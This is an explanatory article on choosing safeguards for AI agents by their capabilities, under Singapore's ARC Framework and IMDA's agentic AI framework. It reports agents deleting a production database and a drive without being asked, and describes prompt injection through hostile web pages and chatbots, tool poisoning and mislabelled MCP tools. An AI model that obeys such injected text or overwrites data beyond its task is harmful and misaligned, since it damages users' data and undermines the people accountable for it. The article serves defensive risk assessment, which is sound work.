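# Choosing safeguards for AI agents by what they can do: tools, internet access and file access

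## What does it mean to choose an agent's safeguards by its capabilities?

An agentic AI system is software in which one or more language models plan and use tools over several steps to reach a user's goal. The tools may search the web, edit files, run code or make payments. A mistake or an attack can therefore delete a file or leak a record, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Organisations that deploy these systems can choose safeguards for each one by listing what it can do, identifying the risks that each ability brings, and requiring controls for the risks that matter in that setting. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has published a detailed version of this method, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework.

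*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), the paper that sets out the framework, describes two hypothetical agents. Researcher takes a question from a user, clarifies its scope, plans the work, searches the web and compiles a report. Vibe Coder builds simple web apps for people who cannot program. It writes the code, runs the app on the local machine, shows the user a preview and then deploys the app to a staging environment, which is a test copy of the live service. It changes files, databases and system settings as it works, and it can also search the web.

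Suppose an organisation wrote one list of safeguards for both Vibe Coder and Researcher. A list designed for Vibe Coder would call for an isolated place to run code, limits on which database tables the agent may change, and a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. Researcher runs no code and has no database, so its developers would have to document protections against things it cannot do. If the list instead concentrated on Researcher's risks, such as hostile web pages and false claims in the report, Vibe Coder could still wipe a database. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* cites reports that Replit's coding assistant wiped a production database during a code freeze, and that an "Antigravity" agent deleted a developer's D: drive while clearing a cache.

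Researcher still needs safeguards because it reads pages that strangers wrote. Khoo and colleagues rate the risk of attack through malicious websites four out of five for impact and five out of five for likelihood. Researcher's list of safeguards should be shorter than Vibe Coder's and contain different items.

An organisation could also assess every system from scratch. Khoo and colleagues accept this as an interim measure but call it unsustainable, because each new deployment, configuration change or added ability would require another assessment.

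### Tools, attacks and controls

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on what an agent is. Agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence. An agent is built around a language model, with instructions that define its role and often a memory of earlier work. The model by itself only produces output such as text. A tool turns that output into an action. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a file name, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result.

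The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. A service provider sets up an "MCP server" in front of its service, and any agent that uses the protocol can then discover and call the server's tools. This makes it easy to add new tools, including unsafe ones. IMDA warns that an untrusted server may contain code that sends the user's data elsewhere. When GovTech gave its own staff two coding assistants in October 2025, it allowed no MCP servers in the first phase. Meanwhile, it tested a scheme that let developers reach only servers on an approved list, or allowlist.

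Prompt injection is the attack that comes up most often with agents that read outside material. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and can confuse the two. An attacker plants text in a web page or document, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. Google and three Singapore agencies tested for this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One of the agents' jobs was to check third-party chatbots for safety, so the testers tried a malicious chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. In some instances the agent followed the instructions and went to arbitrary web addresses. An attacker may also aim at exfiltration, which means getting private data sent to someone who should not have it.

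A control is a safeguard that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. A sandbox is a control that limits the harm from a failure by running the agent in an isolated environment, which restricts the files, networks and programs it can reach. Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. IMDA's example is a coding assistant that may not need a broad web search tool because it already has a curated copy of the latest software documentation. Other controls include filters on the text that enters or leaves the model, human approval of certain actions, and logs.

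IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding software enforces over limits that exist only as instructions to the model. If a developer only writes "do not use this tool" in the prompt, an injected instruction can make the model call the tool anyway. If the developer blocks the tool in software, that call fails.

### What counts as a capability

Khoo and colleagues define capabilities as the actions that a system "can autonomously execute" with the tools and resources it has. GovTech Singapore defines a capability more precisely, as an action paired with the tool or resource that enables it. Running code, for example, pairs executing with a Python interpreter or a terminal, and modifying documents pairs editing with access to the file system or to a service such as Google Docs. An agent needs both the action and the means to perform it, so it lacks the capability to search the internet if it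 has search software but no network connection, and the capability to run code if it has a terminal but no permission to execute commands.

An organisation can remove a capability and its risks by taking away either the tool or the access it needs, which may be easier than guarding against misuse. An agent can also gain a capability without any change to its model or code, for example when an administrator opens a network port or widens a permission. A list of capabilities can therefore go out of date whenever permissions change.

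One reason to list actions rather than tools is that, as Khoo and colleagues point out, many tools do the same thing. Google SERP, Serper, SerpAPI and Perplexity's search service all let an agent search the web. A single tool can also do many things. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read proposed code changes, which is fairly harmless, and commit code, which is riskier. Rules for each tool would multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. Actions are also easier to discuss with people outside engineering. A manager who has never heard of MCP can still explain what harm it would do if the agent deleted the customer records.

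Khoo and colleagues also hold that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the number of capabilities alone is a weak guide to risk. An agent whose only outside action is making payments could do more harm than one that searches, summarises and draws pictures. Khoo and colleagues partly allow for this by adding that the effect is strongest where the capabilities have a significant impact.

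Pairing actions with tools suits some items on the ARC list better than others. The list includes planning and conversation, which depend only on the language model itself, so a developer can't remove them and still have an agent.

"Capability" has two other common meanings in this field. The first is measured skill, which is how researchers who evaluate models use the word. For example, GovTech Singapore quotes a score of 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. That score measures how well the model repairs software when it has the tools to do so. Without tools, the same model in a chat window cannot change any files, let alone delete a folder, as a much weaker model could with a terminal and the right permissions. Skill still affects how often an agent makes mistakes and how much it could do with a given tool. In the ARC Framework, skill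 belongs with the language model, which Khoo and colleagues treat as a component of the agent, separate from its capabilities.

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and lets any program that holds it use that resource. "Capability-based security" means building a system around such tokens. It is a way to enforce access, whereas an ARC capability describes what a system can do once all its access is counted. Such tokens can be used to limit what an AI agent can do. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 that works under something close to one. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may access and limits the size of the bank transfer, and the hardware blocks any action outside those terms.

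### Range of actions and autonomy

Two agents with the same tools can differ greatly in how much they do without asking. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", for which it gives "capabilities" as another name, from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, and it depends on the agent's tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal. It depends on the instructions, which may prescribe every step or leave the plan to the agent's judgment, and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent in four versions:

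| | Smaller range of actions | Larger range of actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists the files in a directory, needs approval to read any of them, cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and modifies files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

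IMDA counts the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how severe a failure would be, and the agent's autonomy among those that determine how likely a failure is. Removing an agent's permission to write to a database prevents it from deleting records through that route, whereas requiring approval for each deletion protects the records only as long as the person approving pays attention. IMDA warns that people who review many requests tire of them and come to trust a system that has usually been right.

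Organisations can also adjust an agent's autonomy without changing which actions it can take. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy can read files, edit them and run commands. By default, it reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Users can relax these defaults for a low-risk project.

The word "autonomously" in the ARC definition blurs this line somewhat, because a strict reading would exclude anything an agent can do only with approval. It is more sensible to say that an agent which needs approval before every edit has the capability to edit files, and that the approval is a control on it. Otherwise, the agent's list of risks would leave out the risks of editing, which are the reason for requiring approval. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams*, a guide for organisations that adopt the framework, supports this reading by listing human approval before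 high-impact actions as one of the ARC controls.

### Who made the frameworks, and whether they are binding

GovTech Singapore's Responsible AI team developed the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework, and the project's website has a citation date of July 2025. Shaun Khoo and Jessica Foo of GovTech and Roy Ka-Wei Lee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design released a paper on the framework on 22 December 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

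IMDA's framework is a separate document with a wider scope. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA issued version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Much of the framework covers who answers for an agent's actions, when a person must approve them, and what users need to know. IMDA gives a short table of sample technical controls and refers readers to the ARC Framework and a draft addendum from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency for a more comprehensive list.

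Compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary. The law firm Rödl (2026) states that it creates no legally binding obligations, though it may shape what supervisors and industry come to expect. In May 2026, the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry's written reply, MDDI (2026), described the framework as guidance. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a briefing from another law firm, says organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do. In a July 2026 reply, MDDI said that existing laws already address many AI risks, and gave fair-employment rules as its example.

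This may change. In October 2026, the broadcaster CNA reported that the government was considering tighter protection as systems grow more autonomous (*Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

The ARC Framework also appears to have no legal force, judging by how GovTech Singapore presents it. GovTech tells governance teams to add capabilities for their own industry, set their own thresholds and replace controls that their infrastructure cannot support. Its *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) refers to controls that teams "can apply". An organisation that adopts the framework can still require its own developers to follow it, so when Khoo and colleagues write that a system must have a certain control, the obligation is internal to that organisation.

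### From capability profile to residual risk

A development team first lists the system's capabilities in a capability profile. It then looks up the matching entries in the risk register, the organisation's reference list of risks, and adds the baseline risks that come from the parts and design common to all agents. The team scores each risk for impact and likelihood in its own setting and sets aside those that fall below the organisation's relevance threshold. For each remaining risk, the register lists controls, some more binding than others, and the team adopts or adapts them. Finally, the team judges the residual risk, which is the risk left with the controls in place, and adds further measures if it is too high. For Researcher, the profile includes internet and search access, which brings the risk of prompt injection through malicious websites. Khoo and colleagues score this risk high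 enough to keep it on the list and attach three controls: guardrails that check incoming text for attacks, filtering of web content before it enters the prompt, and structured search services in place of scraping pages. Some risk remains even with all three, because a guardrail trained on past attacks may miss a new one.

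## How is a capability profile drawn up and turned into a list of risks?

A development team draws up a capability profile by writing down what its system does and matching each function to a capability on a fixed list. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide on the ARC website, gives two easy examples. A system that emails people by itself has the Official Communication capability, and one that writes and runs Python has Code Execution.

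### Three sources of risk

Khoo and colleagues trace each risk to a component, to the system's design or to a capability. The components are a single agent's language model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how agents connect and hand work to one another, which roles and permissions they have, and how well people can monitor and trace what they do. The baseline risks come from components and design. GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* gives the example of a single "super-user" agent with access to all private data, which endangers privacy whatever the system is for.

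Capabilities differ from one system to the next. Khoo and colleagues list 13 capabilities in three groups. Cognitive capabilities concern how the system plans and decides, interaction capabilities concern its exchanges with people and other systems, and operational capabilities concern what it does in its own computing environment.

| Group | Capability | What the system can do | Risks in the register |
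|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Planning & Goal Management | Turn a broad instruction into steps and adjust them | 2 |
| | Agent Delegation | Assign subtasks to other agents and coordinate them | 2 |
| | Tool Use | Choose the best tool for a subtask | 1 |
| **Interaction** | Natural Language Communication | Converse with people and write text | 0 |
| | Multimodal Understanding & Generation | Take in or produce images, audio or video | 6 |
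| | Official Communication | Publish messages for the organisation without human oversight | 2 |
| | Business Transactions | Make payments, bookings and commitments | 2 |
| | Internet & Search Access | Search and read the web | 2 |
| | Computer Use | Operate a computer through its mouse, buttons and keyboard | 2 |
| | Other Programmatic Interfaces | Exchange data with outside systems through their software interfaces | 1 |
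| **Operational** | Code Execution | Write, run and debug code | 2 |
| | File & Data Management | Create, read, change and query files and databases | 4 |
| | System Management | Change system settings, access controls and computing resources | 2 |

The last column counts entries in the draft register that Khoo and colleagues published with their paper. The register lists 46 risks, including 18 baseline risks and 28 that depend on capabilities.

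The zero for Natural Language Communication looks like a classification mistake. Six risks of generated content, including invented facts, copyrighted text and unqualified medical or legal advice, are listed under Multimodal Understanding & Generation, although a text-only agent can produce all of them. GovTech Singapore's developer guide lists the same six under Natural Language Communication, and Khoo and colleagues score them for Researcher, which has no multimodal capability. A team that followed the list without checking it would miss the risk that a text-only agent invents facts.

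The developer guide also uses an earlier list of capabilities, with an entry for reasoning and a single entry for tool use and delegation. Two teams could therefore describe the same system differently if they followed different documents, so an organisation should use one version throughout.

If one agent in a system has a capability, the whole system has it. GovTech Singapore illustrates this with a fact-checking system of six agents. One plans the work, one splits a statement into claims, one decides which claims need checking, one weighs the evidence, one searches the web and one searches an internal knowledge base. Only the web searcher reads outside pages, but the profile lists Internet & Search Access for the whole system. This makes sense because the agents pass information to one another, so content from a hostile page the web searcher reads can reach the agent that weighs the evidence.

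The rule does leave some good design choices out of the profile. IMDA points out that splitting work among specialised agents lets a developer give each one a narrow set of tools and permissions. A system built this way gets the same capability profile as one that gives every tool to a single agent. The difference appears only in the baseline risks about roles and permissions, and later in the scores.

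### How a register entry is built

Each register entry needs a source, a failure mode and at least one hazard. A failure mode is a way the system can go wrong. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three. In agent failure, the agent performs badly, behaves unreliably or pursues the wrong aim. In external manipulation, an attacker tricks the agent. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent depends on breaks, is inadequate or falls under an attacker's control.

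The hazard is the harm that follows. The four security hazards are harm to data, to applications, to infrastructure and networks, and to the system that controls identities and access. The five safety hazards are illegal activity (including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation.

Entry 041, for example, is the risk that an agent overwrites or deletes files or database tables when nobody asked it to. It comes from the File & Data Management capability. Khoo and colleagues give it two failure modes, agent failure and external manipulation, and class it as a security hazard to data and applications. The agent might misread a request to clear out test data and drop the wrong table, or it might obey an instruction that an attacker hid in a document. Clearer instructions from the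 user could prevent the misreading but would do little against the attacker. A team therefore needs to know which failure modes an entry covers before picking controls. The printed register has no column for failure modes, so readers must work them out from a short description of when the risk arises and what results.

Four components, three aspects of design and 13 capabilities make 20 possible sources of risk. Combining each source with each of three failure modes and nine hazards gives 540 candidate risks. Many of these are nonsense, and Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in the instructions. They suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, and they say that a real example or a study supports each risk in their draft.

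This keeps the register short enough to use but leaves out failures that nobody has published yet. GovTech Singapore partly makes up for this by asking each team to imagine the worst that could happen if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it.

### The lists for Researcher and Vibe Coder

Researcher has three capabilities: planning, natural language communication and internet access. Under the printed register, it has 28 risks, including 18 baseline risks, two for planning, two for internet access and the six on generated content. The paper's scored table for Researcher also has 28 rows, but Khoo and colleagues write that 38 risks apply. Vibe Coder has seven capabilities, and the register yields 37 risks for them. Khoo and colleagues give 48, more than the whole register contains.

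The totals probably come from a longer draft. Khoo and colleagues say that Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher. If both totals include the same number of baseline risks, *b*, then 48 − *b* = 2(38 − *b*), so *b* is 28, not the printed 18. That would leave Researcher with ten capability risks, the same number as in the printed register. The paper also cites risks numbered 053 and 054, but the printed register stops at 046. The method works the same way with either register, but a team that checks its own list against the paper's totals will wrongly conclude that it has missed about ten risks.

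### Are capabilities a better basis than tools?

Khoo and colleagues give three arguments for organising risks by capability. They acknowledge that the framework has not been evaluated empirically, so the arguments depend on their logic and the worked examples.

The argument that tools and actions do not match up one to one holds up well for search, where one set of risks covers every search service. The choice of tool still matters because tools are a component in the framework and bring four baseline risks of their own, including weak authentication and "tool poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a tool or replaces it. Khoo and colleagues rate tool poisoning as very unlikely for Researcher because they consider its search tools, such as DuckDuckGo, trustworthy. A team that changes the search service keeps the same capability profile but has to check the new supplier.

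The argument is weaker for a tool that does many things, such as GitHub's MCP server. The ARC list does not separate reading proposed code changes from committing code. Retrieving information from an outside service and pushing code to a remote repository both fall under Other Programmatic Interfaces. The register's only risk for that capability is that the agent misuses an interface it does not know well. An agent that publishes faulty code through an interface it knows well would not match that entry.

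Another argument for using capabilities is that they let an organisation treat systems differently without assessing each one from scratch. The organisation writes down the risks of running code once, and they apply to every system that runs code. In the printed register, Vibe Coder has 19 capability risks, nearly twice Researcher's ten. Its full list is only about a third longer, with 37 risks to Researcher's 28, because both lists include the same 18 baseline risks. Much of the distinction between systems therefore has to come from the scores for impact and likelihood.

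The profile doesn't filter risks within a capability, so the resulting list can include risks that don't apply to the system. For example, File & Data Management covers both reading and writing. The fact-checking system can only read its internal knowledge base, but its developers still had to score the risk that it would overwrite or delete files. They gave this risk the minimum score for both impact and likelihood because the system has no write access.

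IMDA makes finer distinctions, separating agents that can only read and retrieve information from agents that can also modify it. It also groups tools by the systems they reach: those confined to a sandbox, which cannot affect any other system; those that work on the organisation's internal systems; and those that connect to external services.

These distinctions matter for the four file risks in the ARC register. An agent that only reads cannot delete anything, but it can still overload a database with queries, expose sensitive records or pick up planted instructions from a file. An agent that edits a sandboxed copy of the data can ruin the copy, while one that edits the organisation's live records can disrupt the work of everyone who uses them. An agent that sends data to an outside service can also leak it to the company that runs the service.

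Scoring a few risks that cannot occur wastes only a little time, but a broad category can also hide a change, which is more serious. If an administrator gave the fact-checker write access to its knowledge base, the fact-checker's capability profile would stay the same. A reviewer comparing the old and new profiles would therefore see no reason to revisit the minimum score for deletion.

An organisation could keep the 13 capability categories and add two columns to the declaration form, one for read or write access and one for the systems the agent reaches. This would be simpler than splitting every category by read or write access and by the three levels of reach, which would produce 78 categories, many of them meaningless.

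The remaining argument, that people without technical training understand actions, is plausible for payments, emails and deleted files, but less so for the cognitive group. "Tool Use" in the framework means choosing among tools. Researcher has a search tool but lacks the Tool Use capability because it has only one tool. A developer who filled in the form without reading the definitions would probably tick Tool Use anyway. An agent that browses the web by moving a mouse also seems to fit both Computer Use and Internet & Search Access. Khoo and colleagues report no test of whether different people give the same system the same profile. A simple test would be to give ten people the same system description and compare their answers.

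The broad categories are still a sensible way to organise a register, since a list organised by tool would need constant rewriting. But they don't describe an individual system in enough detail unless its permissions are listed next to them.

### Who declares the profile and who checks it

Khoo and colleagues make developers responsible for declaring their system's capabilities, the relevant risks and the controls in a simple form or checklist. A central governance team then validates and audits the answers. Standard forms also let the organisation see its risks across all its systems.

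Developers know their system best, but they have a reason to leave capabilities off the form, because each one means more risks to score and perhaps more controls to build. The central team therefore needs a way to check the form. IMDA recommends that organisations issue and track every agent's identity and permissions from one central system, mainly to stop agents from multiplying without oversight. An auditor could use the same records to check declarations. If a form lists no file access but the agent's account can write to a shared drive, either the form or the account needs correcting.

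GovTech has automated part of this work. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee) describes an open-source web tool that stores the framework's capabilities, risks and controls in YAML, a text format that people and programs can read. Each risk and control has an ID, and the files record which belong together. When the governance team edits the files, every later assessment uses the new version, and the version history shows who was using which rules.

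A user gives ARCvisor a link to the system's public code on GitHub or fills in a form about the system's purpose, tools, data and human checks. A language model writes a description of the system, which the user can correct. Another model compares the description with the list of capabilities and ticks the ones that seem to apply. The user reviews the ticks, and ordinary software looks up the matching risks. A model then explains how each risk could arise in this system and proposes scores for impact and likelihood, which the user can change. After the user sets thresholds, ARCvisor recommends controls. The user marks which ones exist or are planned and describes the residual risk. The result is a Word document for auditors.

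Fixed rules map capabilities to risks, so two users who tick the same boxes start with the same list of risks. Mistakes are most likely where a model picks the capabilities or scores the risks. A missed capability is harder to notice than a bad score, because it leaves all its risks off the list, while the user can see and question a score. ARCvisor still uses a small OpenAI model to pick the capabilities and a stronger one to score the risks. An organisation can swap the models, and it may be better to use the stronger one for picking capabilities.

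Code also doesn't fully show what a system can do. A program may contain a function that writes to a database but run under an account that has only read access. The reviewer has to supply facts like the account's permissions.

Foo and colleagues tested ARCvisor in a small pilot inside their own organisation. People from governance and engineering teams used it on real agentic systems the organisation was considering deploying. In a survey afterwards, they rated its usability 4.8 out of 5 on average and its accuracy 4.4. All of them said ARCvisor cut assessment time by more than half compared with working by hand. One participant reported that it had missed a capability of his system.

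The pilot suggests that staff find the tool convenient, but it is weaker evidence that the profiles are right, because the accuracy figure is the users' opinion. Foo and colleagues did not compare the results with profiles drawn up by independent experts. The users may have missed the same capabilities as the model, especially since they started from boxes the model had already ticked. Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, but do not give its size, and say that the results may not carry over to large organisations or other industries.

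### When someone adds a tool after approval

A profile describes a system as it is when the team files it. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which events trigger a review, including technical events such as tool modifications and model updates. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as rewording a prompt, a full governance review for material changes such as a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. It does not place new tools in any of these tiers.

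When a team adds a tool, the capability profile can help it decide whether to reassess the risks. If the tool does something the system could already do, with the same permissions and reach, the capability risks stay the same and the team only has to vet the tool and its supplier. If the tool adds a capability, turns read access into write access or connects the agent to an outside service, the team should rescore the risks in the register. Some tools, especially command-line shells, need extra care because they add many capabilities at once.

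Someone has to notice the change first, which is difficult with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, allows a server's list of tools to change over time. The agent's software, called the client, requests the current list. A server that offered only a search function when the governance team approved it may offer a function for deleting records a month later. The list may also depend on the permissions sent with the request, so the same agent can have different tools for different users.

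The Model Context Protocol specification provides for notices of such changes. It recommends but does not require that servers that have declared support for notices send one when their list changes. The notice goes only to client software that has subscribed, so the organisation has to arrange for it to reach whoever approved the system.

Companies have begun to control agents' access to MCP servers. Tencent's CodeBuddy asks for a trust check the first time a user connects a new server, then applies rules that allow a tool, block it or require the user's approval. The trust check alone would not catch a tool added later to a server the user had already accepted. GovTech initially allowed its coding assistants no MCP servers and is now opening access one service at a time, starting with the design service Figma. It will add others, such as the code-hosting service GitLab, according to demand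 and risk. This is slower, but it lets GovTech examine each server before any agent depends on it.

### What MCP tool annotations declare

An MCP server can attach annotations to a tool, which are short labels that describe how the tool behaves. In a blog post on the subject, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four labels that bear on risk:

| Annotation | What it declares | Assumed if missing |
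|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, beyond adding to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, beyond a closed domain | True |

These labels add some of the detail missing from ARC's broad categories. The read-only label matches IMDA's distinction between reading and writing. The open-world label roughly matches IMDA's question about which systems the agent reaches, but "external" can mean outside the company network or outside the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs.

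By default, clients should assume that an unlabelled tool can change or destroy things and reach the outside world. Many servers provide no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

A server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files, so a client needs another reason to trust the server before relying on its labels. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat these labels, called annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, adds that clients should never decide how to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server.

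The protocol's developers argued over this when they designed the annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use information it could not trust. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients trust a server because a user installed it. Those are weak grounds for trust when an organisation is accountable for what its agents do.

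Annotations from a server the organisation runs itself are more useful. A developer could copy them into the first draft of a profile, and a client could skip the confirmation step for read-only tools and show a warning before destructive ones. These annotations may still contain mistakes, though, and they do not restrict what a tool can do. The blog post recommends network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

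If the fact-checker reached its knowledge base through an MCP server, a read-only label would only weakly justify giving deletion the minimum score. A database account without write permission would justify it much better, because the database would block deletions regardless of the label.

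## How do impact and likelihood scores decide which risks need controls?

In the ARC Framework, impact and likelihood scores run from 1 to 5, and a risk needs controls only if its scores reach the organisation's relevance threshold. Even a simple system like Researcher starts with 28 risks, so the scores and the threshold largely determine how much work its developers have to do.

GovTech Singapore describes the levels of the two scales as follows:

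| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | Catastrophic: loss above $1 million, major irreversible harm to people, criminal liability | Very high: almost certain, happens regularly in similar systems, needs only basic access |
| **4** | Severe: loss of $100,000 to $1 million, some reversible harm to people, major damage to reputation | High: likely, seen in comparable systems, needs only common tools |
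| **3** | Moderate: loss of $10,000 to $100,000, minor reversible harm such as stress, unhappy customers | Moderate: may occur in certain circumstances, needs achievable conditions or a moderately skilled attacker |
| **2** | Minor: loss below $10,000, no harm to people, internal inefficiency | Low: unlikely, needs insider knowledge or a more capable attacker |
| **1** | Negligible: little or no consequence | Very low: rare, needs an improbable combination of factors or extraordinary resources |

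The dollar amounts make impact scores fairly easy to check. A reviewer who doubts a score of 3 can ask whether the failure would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. GovTech tells governance teams to calibrate the scales to their own organisation, which makes sense because a loss that is minor for a bank could close a small firm. Harm to people is harder to score because levels 3 and 4 cover reversible harm and level 5 covers major irreversible harm, so a small but permanent injury fits none of them.

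The likelihood scale has no numbers and no time period. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 runs. If it runs once a week, nobody may ever see the mistake. If it runs 1,000 times a day, the mistake happens about every ten days. Two reviewers who agree about how the agent behaves could therefore reasonably score the same risk 1 and 5. Adding a period to the scale, such as a year of normal use, would prevent this disagreement.

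### What goes into a score

Khoo and colleagues say that impact depends on the domain, the use case, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. An invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in legal work, and a hiring tool can do more damage than one for office chores. Likelihood depends on the failure mode and, for attacks, on how easy they are to repeat and what access they require. The organisation's general security also affects likelihood, because it may make the agent harder to exploit.

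Impact and likelihood scores depend mostly on the deployment, so a team can't reuse another team's scores just because the two systems have the same capability profile. If a marketing department and a legal department deploy the same agent, they start with the same list of risks but may decide that different ones need controls.

IMDA's factors for impact include the domain, the data, the scope of the agent's actions, its access to external systems and how easily someone can undo what it does. For example, an agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to a customer. The factors for likelihood include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to external systems. In version 1.5, IMDA added two more likelihood factors. One is the use of agents that an outside party provides or operates, since the organisation may have little view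 of how they work. The other is the complexity of the system, for example when several agents make decisions together and feed results back to one another.

IMDA lists external access as a factor in both impact and likelihood, because it can spread harm to outside systems and exposes the agent to attack. Risks from web access therefore tend to score high on both scales, so they will exceed almost any threshold for requiring controls.

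IMDA gives no weights for its factors, so two teams can agree on all of them and still choose different scores. The factors also describe a whole use case, whereas an ARC team scores one risk at a time. Autonomy, for example, might make a bad plan much more likely but have no effect on whether the model's supplier is trustworthy.

Likelihood is usually harder to judge than impact, and some organisations leave it out. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, replaced its own IT helpdesk with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, which the agent handles without an engineer. For the next 30%, an engineer must approve each fix. The top tier holds the last 10%, including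 production deployments and security changes. Dayos can leave out likelihood because every type of request on its list arrives regularly. An ARC team starts from a register of everything that could go wrong, and without a likelihood score it would have to treat far-fetched attacks the same as common ones.

### Where the threshold falls

GovTech Singapore offers three thresholds as illustrations:

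- Conservative, for healthcare, finance, law and government: impact and likelihood are both at least 3, or impact is at least 4 whatever the likelihood.
- Moderate, for online shops, software services and professional firms: impact and likelihood are both at least 3.
- Aggressive, for internal tools and early-stage startups: impact is at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact is 5 whatever the likelihood.

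Scoring impact and likelihood on five-point scales gives a grid of 25 cells. In the grid below, C, M and A mark the cells where a risk needs controls under the conservative, moderate and aggressive rules. P marks the cells where a risk needs controls under a fourth rule, which GovTech uses in a worked example and which requires the product of the two scores to be above 9.

| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
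|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact 5** | C A | C A P | C M A P | C M A P | C M A P |
| **Impact 4** | C | C | C M A P | C M A P | C M A P |
| **Impact 3** | – | – | C M | C M P | C M P |
| **Impact 2** | – | – | – | – | P |
| **Impact 1** | – | – | – | – | – |

The conservative rule covers 13 cells, the moderate rule nine, the aggressive rule eight and the product rule ten. These counts are only a rough guide to strictness, because real risks are not spread evenly across the grid.

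The aggressive rule is stricter than the moderate rule for risks that score 5 for impact and 1 or 2 for likelihood, although the moderate rule is supposed to be the more cautious one. For example, a failure that would bring criminal liability but could happen only if an attacker had extraordinary resources scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. A startup that follows the aggressive rule must find controls for this risk, but an online shop that follows the moderate rule can ignore it.

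This is probably an oversight. GovTech's moderate rule is meant to balance speed against customer trust and compliance, and that goal gives little reason to ignore catastrophes. Adding "or impact is 5" to the rule would fix this. The rule would then cover 11 cells, including all eight that the aggressive rule covers.

GovTech's guide also gives two sample thresholds that differ from these three. A conservative bank might count any risk that scores at least 3 for impact and at least 2 for likelihood, while a startup might require at least 4 for impact and at least 2 for likelihood. The bank's rule covers 12 cells. Compared with the conservative rule above, it adds risks that score 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood but leaves out severe and catastrophic risks with a likelihood of 1. A hospital that wants to be conservative would have to choose between these two rules.

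Khoo and colleagues describe the threshold as a minimum score on each scale, with no exception for catastrophes. For Researcher, the company in their example requires at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which covers only six combinations of scores. A risk scored below 4 for likelihood is therefore excluded, however high its impact. An organisation that could not survive a certain kind of failure needs to add an exception for it.

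### Multiplying the scores

GovTech Singapore applied the product rule to its six-agent fact-checking system. It writes the threshold as "3*3" and keeps only risks whose impact and likelihood scores multiply to more than 9. The notation is easy to misread as the moderate rule, which requires at least 3 on each scale. The moderate rule would keep a risk that scores 3 on both scales, but GovTech drops it because its product is exactly 9.

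The product rule also keeps a risk that scores 2 for impact and 5 for likelihood, a product of 10. This can give odd results. A hypothetical $5,000 loss with a 95% chance of happening in a year costs $4,750 a year on average, while a $50,000 loss with a 30% chance costs $15,000. On GovTech's scales, the smaller risk would plausibly score 2 and 5, and the larger one 3 and 3, a product of only 9. The team would then have to address the smaller risk but could ignore the larger one, which costs about three times as much on average.

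In the example, the team scored 35 risks and kept six. Four concern prompt injection through hostile websites, planted data in the knowledge base, tools that do not check their inputs, and a language model with poor safety training. The other two are the system inventing facts and relying on unreliable websites.

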